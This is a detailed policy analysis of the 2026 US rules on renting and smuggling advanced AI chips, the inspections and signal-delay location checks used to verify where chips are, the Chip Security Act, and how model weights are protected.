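Four days after Malaysia's trade minister announced the disclosure plan, BIS released a rule aimed at both smuggled chips and rented ones. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so companies must comply at once, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the rule rather than BIS. The Treasury Secretary had just complained about Commerce's delay over Megaspeed.

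National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes three ways a Chinese company could get the computing power of chips it was not allowed to buy. It could rent time on them abroad, have them smuggled through a third country, or design its own chips and have a foreign factory make them. BIS tightened its controls on all three.

### Five countries named as diversion risks

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and companies inside those countries need one to pass the chips on. BIS's reason was "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives that one reason for all five countries.

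The public evidence is much stronger for some of the five countries than for others. According to the National Law Review, the four Asian countries were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, out of proportion to their economies. The smuggling cases involve Singapore, Malaysia and, if press reports about Supermicro's buyer are right, Thailand. Indonesia's connection is weaker, since Megaspeed's chips there may still be in data centres. None of the prosecutions described above involves Brazil. BIS may know of cases that are not public, but outsiders cannot tell. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) lists the choice of countries among the questions the rule raises. Taiwan is not on the list, although many of the Supermicro servers allegedly went through it.

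Most other friendly countries are better off than they would have been under the 2025 framework. Suppose that a local company with no Chinese owners or customers orders 5,000 H100s. The treatment of the order, based on the review policies that A&O Shearman and the National Law Review describe, depends on where the company is:

| Buyer's country | Licence needed | How BIS reviews the application |
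|---|---|---|
| Poland | No | Not applicable |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Presumes approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has approved every recipient by name | Presumes approval |
| Singapore | Yes | Case by case |
| China | Yes | Case by case, with a cap on volume and other conditions |

On paper, then, a Singaporean company has a weaker claim to a licence than a Saudi one. BIS may approve most Singaporean applications quickly, but it is too early to know.

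Officials reviewing applications for the five countries consider American security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A company's chances therefore depend partly on what that government does. The test of export controls could be awkward for Singapore and Malaysia, because neither enforces another country's unilateral controls. If BIS marks them down for that, it will in effect be pressing them to copy American rules, as Australia and Britain largely did to get their AUKUS exemption.

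The Commerce Secretary can add a country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. A&O Shearman describes that power but no procedure for removing a country. BIS could presumably remove one by amending its regulations, as it did to promote the UAE, but a government that wants its country off the list has no published target to meet.

The US Commerce Department has publicly warned that it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider measures against them, including import restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could be put on the Entity List or face temporary export bans. Import restrictions could also hurt businesses that have never handled an AI chip. In 2025 BIS offered governments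 a larger chip allocation in return for assurances. It now offers a better chance of getting licences, backed by the threat of import restrictions.

### The exemption for American companies

No licence is necessary if the ultimate consignee or end user is headquartered in the United States or has an American ultimate parent. The exporter must instead report each month's transactions by the first business day of the next month. According to the National Law Review, the reports cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Johor while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence decision.

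The security argument for this is that American courts have jurisdiction over an American parent, and that the companies that posed as end users in the known cases were mostly Asian. But American nationality is not much of a safeguard by itself. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty to smuggling. A similar firm could now name itself as the end user in Singapore and receive chips without prior review, though BIS would at least have its name in a monthly report.

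American companies' overseas data centres may also face limits. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the president has recently commented on possible restrictions, but it is unclear what policy might follow.

### A partner one day and a diversion risk the next

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and BIS released the rule the next day. The rule does not legally conflict with the declaration, because the signatories agreed that AI technology needs protection from theft and illicit transfer but did not promise to sell each other chips without a licence. An American official could present the rule as a way to carry out the declaration.

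The apparent contradiction comes mostly from two meanings of the word "trusted". The diplomats who run Pax Silica use "trusted partner" for a government that has something to contribute to AI supply chains and is willing to cooperate. BIS needs to know whether a chip sold to a company in Singapore will stay there, and a country with a friendly government can still have many trading firms that nobody has vetted. BIS had already made this distinction in July, when it promoted the UAE but kept the licence requirement for most Emirati companies.

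This explains less than it seems to, because officials reviewing an application also judge the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS, which means judging Singapore's government. By Singapore's account, the cooperation failed on the American side. The UAE, unlike Singapore, also got a way for named companies to earn approval. Singapore's ministries seem to want something similar. In a joint statement quoted in CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls*, they said they were discussing with American officials how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies".

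Israel, another signatory, is affected by a different part of the rule. A chip designer usually hires a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, and often a separate firm to package and test them. To stop Chinese designers from doing this, BIS now requires foundries and packaging firms to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". According to Holland & Knight, a designer cannot be authorized if its headquarters are outside Taiwan and the countries in columns A:1 and A:5. Israel is in neither column, so a Tel Aviv start-up that has its processors made in Taiwan faces immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved it.

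Israeli buyers can still order AI chips without a licence, and BIS did not accuse Israel of diversion. The designers lose out because BIS used existing Country Groups as a shortcut. If the US government regards Israel as a close partner in AI supply chains, it will probably have to write an exception.

### When renting out chips needs a licence

The second main control applies everywhere outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews these applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions.

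An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out at 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or just under 758 chips. At about $35,000 each, they would cost roughly $26.5 million. The National Law Review worked out the equivalents for newer hardware:

| Nvidia hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
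| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit is low for training the largest models. TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP comes to 750,000 trillion operations a second. A cluster of that size would need more than four years at its theoretical peak to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned control on model weights. It could still train smaller models, or run trained ones for many users.

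BIS adds up all the computing power that a data centre provides to companies from the restricted countries. Suppose an operator in Oslo has 5,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a games company in Shenzhen. That is about 9.5 million TPP, which is within the limit. If it then rents 200 more to a bank in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, the total rises to about 12.7 million. Its supplier now needs a licence for any advanced chips it sends to that data centre, including chips for Norwegian customers. The operator also needs BIS's permission for the change, even though it bought its chips lawfully and already has them, because the requirement applies to whoever owns the chips.

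Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings. BIS treats sites as "linked data centers" if a network joins them into one pool that shares resources and balances workloads, even if they are in different cities. But the limit applies to each data centre or linked group, not to each customer, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, provided that none of them had many other Chinese customers. Ten separate clusters would be poorly suited to training one large model, but they would be adequate for smaller experiments or for serving users.

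The same company could also rent chips in Virginia. The National Law Review points out that chips installed in the United States have not left the country, so the rule does not by its terms cover them. That is a large gap if the aim is to keep Chinese companies from using the computing power. BIS may think the gap matters less because American authorities can monitor an American data centre more easily than a Malaysian one.

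### Checking the customer's customers

Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what it knows about a data centre's tenants, so BIS expects it to hold records of the centre's know-your-customer checks. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or a D:5 country. According to the National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the limit through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A Chinese group that moved its AI laboratory into a Singapore company would therefore have gained little if it kept control.

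If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves its doubts first. The burden formally falls on the supplier, but a cautious supplier will not deliver to a data centre that leaves its questions unanswered. This reverses the usual position in export cases, where ignorance helps the exporter because prosecutors have to show what it knew.

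Operators may also have to check whom their customers are working for. A Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners can rent 1,000 H100s freely for its own work. But if it is training a model for a company in Beijing, BIS counts the computing power as provided for the Chinese company. An operator sees who pays and how much electricity the chips draw, but it usually doesn't know what a model is for or who commissioned it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need.

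BIS exempted computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content, such as the next clip in a video app. ByteDance could benefit significantly, since recommendations are the core of TikTok. Exporters have to file information with BIS to use the exemption. A&O Shearman notes that the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

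The exemption makes commercial sense because these systems have little obvious military value. But it will be hard to police, because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and the main safeguard against that is the customer's assurance. The exemption may also become less useful over time, because BIS excludes systems that incorporate AI models able to generate content, even if the systems only make recommendations, and companies increasingly build recommenders with such models.

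Data centres that were already serving restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS applied this deadline to centres providing a "significant volume" of computing power but did not define the phrase. A&O Shearman thinks it is reasonable to read it as more than 12 million TPP.

### What BIS says the rules always meant

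BIS also reinterpreted an older control, which may worry companies more than the new limit does. Since October 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with headquarters or a parent company in China. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that this control was still in force. Many companies thought it covered chips that a Chinese-owned company bought or received, but not chips that stayed in a Malaysian company's data centre while a Chinese customer used them over the network.

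In the preamble to the new rule, BIS wrote that the control "has never been limited" to shipments with a Chinese recipient or end user, as Holland & Knight reports. BIS says the control also applies if a Chinese company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It added that companies that broke the control on this reading should report themselves. A seller that knowingly supplied a data centre with one dominant Chinese tenant in 2024 may therefore have broken the law, although many in the industry thought the arrangement was legal. The reading could matter a great deal for Megaspeed's suppliers if Alibaba was as large a customer as the press has reported.

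The National Law Review mocks this as the discovery of a ban that had supposedly existed unnoticed since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". The critics have a good argument, because BIS had advised that rentals fell outside its rules, and in 2025 it dropped a framework that would have restricted some of them.

BIS can answer that its earlier advice concerned the rental of computing power, whereas this control concerns the shipment of the chips, which is an export whoever uses them later. "For an entity" is also a natural way to describe servers installed for a particular tenant. This position is coherent, but it would be more persuasive if BIS had taken it publicly while the data centres were being built. The 50 per cent test is especially hard to derive from the words "for an entity". A court may eventually have to decide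 whether BIS clarified the control or changed it.

Despite this argument, the new limit would still restrict some data centres that pass the 50 per cent test. One with 10,000 H100s and Chinese tenants using 30 per cent of them would pass that test but exceed the new limit about four times over.

### Costs for operators and limits of enforcement

Much of the work falls on companies that have never dealt with BIS. Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), and operators there did not previously have to tell the government who their customers were. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted by The Straits Times, said most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. An operator may therefore have to choose between breaking a contract and losing its supply of chips.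 Tan suggested letting operators report to the authorities through a confidential channel. That would protect commercial secrets from rivals, but the American supplier would still want to see the information before shipping.

The bank CIMB estimated that the curbs could cut Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. In this worst case, data centres face six months of disruption and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. The loss would be small for an economy that grew 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but it would fall unevenly. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that Western companies own most of Malaysia's largest data centres. If so, many of them can use the American exemption, and local operators will bear most of the delay.

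BIS has power over a foreign operator mainly because it controls the next shipment of chips. An operator that wants to expand has a strong incentive to comply, while one that already has all the chips it needs can ignore BIS for some time, though it risks being added to the Entity List later. BIS also relies on businesses to check the customers they earn money from. A careful supplier may find a parent company in Beijing by reading a company register, but it is much less likely to detect a nominee owner or a tenant that resells its computing power.

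### The responses in Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore avoided criticising the rule. In the joint statement, its ministries called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said they did not condone companies that used Singapore to evade other countries' laws, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. That position goes further than Singapore's own law requires. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, was in the United States when the rule came out. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, she pointed to the roughly 6,000 American companies in Singapore and to new activities there by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She declined to speculate about why American investigators had shared so little. Asked whether Megaspeed had damaged relations, she said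 it was better to look at the whole relationship than at "one part of it, at one point in time", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

Malaysia was equally accommodating. Johari, the trade minister, told data centres to follow the American rules and said they would give investors "clear direction", according to CNA. Amir said, "We will comply". The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, so it has little to gain from a public quarrel. But the trade ministry was still asking Washington how the licences would work, particularly for data centres that serve third parties. It had not yet sent operators an official notice, although their 90 days had begun on 19 November.

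## Checking chips after delivery: inspections and location signals

BIS now expects suppliers to find out who uses a data centre's chips, but a list of customers is little help if the chips have been moved elsewhere. Until recently, officials checked whether chips were still in place mainly by visiting the site. Congress is close to requiring more than site visits, and Nvidia has begun checking some of its own customers.

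### End-use checks

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes how an end-use check works. The bureau's analysts search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments. They notify the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges a date with the US embassy and the host government. At the site, the officer checks that the buyer can account for the goods and is using them as the licence allows.

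The officer then recommends a rating. "Favorable" closes the matter. "Unfavorable" means that the officer found signs of misuse or diversion, and BIS staff are supposed to open an investigative lead. "Unverified" means that the officer could not finish the check, for instance because the company refused access or could not be found. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 38 were unfavorable and 94 were unverified, so in about one check in seven, officials could not establish where the goods were or how the buyer was using them.

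An American officer has no power to search a building in Kuala Lumpur, so an inspection there depends on the company's cooperation and, in practice, on the host government's consent. BIS can apply pressure by refusing later shipments. Since October 2022, it has also been able to add a company to the Entity List if the company's government persistently prevents checks.

Arranging a visit gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, as the replica servers in the Supermicro case suggest. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during the inspection. They recommend that inspectors check everyone's credentials against names submitted in advance, test whether the machines work and look for tampered labels.

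### How many officers and how many checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. The total covers all kinds of controlled items, and BIS does not say how many checks involved AI chips. Export control officers based at embassies and consulates made about 88 per cent of the checks, or roughly 1,600. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that there were 12 of these officers in June 2025, which works out at about 135 checks each.

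BIS has hired since then. In July 2026 its head, Kessler, told a House committee that 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas and asked for money to raise that to 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Kessler said enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips to mainland China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, cites this estimate.

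One visit can cover thousands of chips, because an inspector can check a random sample. Suppose a data centre should hold 5,000 chips but 5 per cent are missing. An inspector who looks for 60 serial numbers chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding that at least one is missing. If only 1 per cent are missing, the chance drops to about 45 per cent. A modest number of well-chosen visits could therefore expose large-scale diversion, though probably not the loss of a few servers.

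To check a sample of a buyer's chips, inspectors need a list of the chips that should be there. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's licence and shipping records show what a buyer has received over time, which may differ from what it holds now. They add that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only the abolished scheme for validated data centres required them.

BIS has also struggled to manage the checks it orders. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers China and Hong Kong, where officers made 174 post-shipment checks in fiscal year 2024 on about 1.79 million exports, or about one for every 10,000. Of the 642 checks in BIS's records for five years, 99 were still open, including 23 that officers had never made. BIS's managers learned this from the auditors, partly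 because their computer system cannot send reminders about overdue checks. The earlier Russia audit found that analysts searched millions of shipping records by hand and used inconsistent methods. One looked back 12 months for suspicious shipments and another five years. These problems concern BIS's own staff and systems, so they could affect checks in Singapore as much as in China.

### Cheaper ways to look

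Avellar and Grunewald suggest that outside auditors, accredited by BIS, could do much of the checking. Something similar already happens at KAUST, a Saudi university whose supercomputer runs on American chips under licence conditions. Alvarez & Marsal is a security consultant there, approved by the Commerce Department. The firm, which discloses its interest in selling such services, cites the project as proof that monitoring need not slow a data centre down.

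An auditor could also inspect by video. Staff would walk through the server room with a camera while the auditor gave unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. This would make it harder to pass off a recorded or AI-generated video as live.

BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective and think it would cause little disruption, because data centres already replace failed chips. In one group of about 1,000 chips, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year.

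Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judged that mail-in and video inspections both fall short on security, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of them. Their doubt about mail-in inspections seems justified for countries near China. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler might get a chip back by courier within the deadline. Only physical inspections and timing a signal to the chip and back met all of CSET's criteria.

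### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks mandatory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

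Under the committee's text, the Commerce Secretary would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which includes periodic on-site audits as well as software, firmware and hardware, so the mechanism need not be part of the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that a company's own attestation could also count.

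The effect of the law would therefore depend heavily on what Commerce chose. A signal that the chip sends with its own key is better evidence than an attestation, which is another signed promise like the end-user statements in the smuggling cases. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal background, points out that "periodic" audit visits need not be unannounced, so a buyer could prepare for them. Commerce could fix this by writing stricter rules than the minimum. It would have less freedom on technology, because the bill limits it to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Companies could use that limit to object to anything still in development.

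The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Two other bills on chip exports to China are also attached. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. However, Commerce might not have to impose the requirement until late 2027.

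### Nvidia's position and its software

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. This is one side's recollection, and Nvidia did not comment, but the company's later conduct supports it.

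In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a program that data centre operators could choose to install to monitor their chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia was also developing a feature that estimates a chip's location from the signal delay between it and Nvidia's servers, starting with the Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100 and H200. On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the program verifies which chips a company has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

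The program already covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the roughly 135,000 that Megaspeed's reported spending would have bought. The new requirement also leaves out customers that are not cloud companies. A front company that sends its servers straight to China has no data centre to monitor, so Nvidia would have to notice that those chips had never appeared. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, and it has already cleared Megaspeed once.

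### Locating a chip by signal delay

A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond and the message must go out and back, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most about 100 × *t* km away. The nearest part of China to Singapore, apart from disputed reefs in the South China Sea, is the island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km away.

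| Reply to a server in Singapore takes | The chip is within | Could it be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 milliseconds | 300 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | No |
| 25 milliseconds | 2,500 km | Yes |

The method can rule places out but cannot show exactly where a chip is. Cables take detours, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to compute its answer, so a chip across the strait in Johor might take 25 milliseconds to reply on a bad connection. That slow reply would not be evidence of smuggling. The operator would have to try again or use a closer server. With several servers, each server's reply time gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where the circles overlap.

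The timing of a response is useful only if the right chip sent it. Advanced AI chips contain a unique secret key, which the manufacturer can match to the chip's identity. In a process called attestation, the server sends a random number and the chip signs it with its key. A smuggler cannot replay an old answer because the number changes every time, and cannot substitute another chip because it would have a different key.

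Smugglers could try to manipulate the signal's timing. Adding delay only makes the chip look as though it might be farther away, which does not help if the chip is supposed to be in Singapore. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an attacker could shorten the delay with dedicated fibre and fast connections. That is a serious problem if the time limit is loose, but in 10 milliseconds even a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum could cover only 1,500 km out and back, which is not enough to reach Hainan. Better attacks would be to extract the key from the chip and use it in a device near the server, or to take control of the server itself.

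Satellite navigation is far more precise but easier to fake, as IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* explains. Internet addresses are even weaker evidence of location. In October 2026 a security firm, Lava, found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at addresses registered in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava warned that someone could have routed traffic from chips elsewhere through China.

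### What the signals miss

Response delay is much less useful for verifying a chip's location close to China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the border, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within about 2 milliseconds to show that it was outside China, and ordinary network delays could take that long. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining the delay with other network evidence when a chip is near a restricted country.

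The method also cannot locate a chip that is switched off, such as one in a warehouse or on a ship. US officials have sometimes tracked chips in transit by hiding devices in selected shipments at high risk of diversion, according to a 2025 Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Once a data centre has registered its chips, missing responses help show when an inspection is needed. If nine chips in 2,000 stop responding over a year, they have probably failed, but if 500 stop in one week, an inspector should visit.

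*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Tech Policy Press) points out that a location check cannot show who is using a chip remotely, so customer checks have to cover chip rentals.

There is little public evidence from tests. Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a rudimentary version of signal timing that works on the H100. That shows the idea is technically possible, but not that it would withstand a well-funded smuggler. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it held across so many of them that it is good evidence on cost. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious signals.

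### Cost, security and the off-switch

Cost is the weakest objection. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost under $1 million and that a network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. At the upper estimate, a year of the server network would cost about as much as 360 H100s.

The security objection is stronger. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers a new way into chips that allies also rely on. Lava's discovery illustrates the danger, although it did not involve a location feature. The firm found the 32 chips because operators had left one of Nvidia's monitoring tools open to the internet, and the tool had a serious flaw that let an outsider crash it. Supporters can answer that chips already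 have keys and monitoring software, so a function that only signs a number adds relatively little risk. Nvidia would still have to keep one more program secure on every exported chip.

Many buyers worry more that a chip able to report its location could also have a hidden off-switch. The worry has some basis, since *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* discusses chips that work out where they are and restrict their own operation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the text forbids off-switches. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from construing the act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That would stop Commerce from using the act to demand an off-switch, but it would not stop a manufacturer from adding one or a later Congress from ordering it.

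China raised the issue publicly in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, had hidden access or tracking features. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features and adopted the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Beijing had its own reasons for raising doubts about American chips, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese ones. But the episode gave Nvidia a commercial motive to play down what its chips could do.

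### Whose chips, and whose records

For partner governments, these checks are partly a question of sovereignty. A delay check is less intrusive than sending an American official into the server room, and a reply within 10 milliseconds shows only that the chip is somewhere within 1,000 km. Fleet Intelligence reveals more, because it gives the US Commerce Department an inventory of a foreign company's chips. An Indonesian ministry might reasonably object to the US government knowing how much computing power it has.

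The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are, and that audits could cover data centres that are not connected to the internet. Leaving the records with companies helps only a little if the company is American and has to open them to officials. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. They might at least improve access, because BIS would have less reason to delay a Malaysian company's next order if it could see that the chips already sold to that company were still in Malaysia. A partner government could also run the location-checking servers and tell BIS only about failed checks, though BIS would then be relying on that government to report them.

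### Why model weights are harder

None of this works for a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. The copy can also fit on a portable drive, since a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte.

Defenders therefore try to stop the copy from leaving, for example by limiting how fast data can flow out. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so it would take a little over two hours to leave through a connection of one gigabit per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights. But a data centre that sends text to 100,000 users at once, at about 200 bytes a second each, needs 160 megabits a second for its ordinary answers. A terabyte of weights hidden in traffic of that volume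 could leave in 14 hours, so operators also have to watch each connection.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests that features for controlling how chips connect to one another could also protect weights from unauthorised access. Nvidia's recent chips can already keep a model encrypted until it reaches a chip that has used its key to prove its identity. In principle, a developer could combine this with a delay check and release a model only to chips that answer from an approved place. This would protect a model in Abu Dhabi from a thief who stole the disks, but not from an insider who could copy the weights from a running system.

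Governments have done less to protect model weights. BIS never enforced the weight-security conditions in its 2025 framework and has since withdrawn them. A developer that now puts its weights in a foreign data centre has to rely mainly on its contract with the operator and on its own engineers.

Tracing a stolen model is possible only in some cases. In November 2026 the researcher Will Depue showed that weights can keep traces of the chip on which a developer first generated them. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that the method's results matched the developers' own statements for 24 models, and that it found signs of restricted Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. The traces identify the type of chip but not its location, so those companies may have rented the chips abroad instead of smuggling them. A developer might be able to recognise a stolen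 copy of its own model in a similar way, but only if the thief published the weights, because a thief who kept them on a private server would expose only the model's answers.
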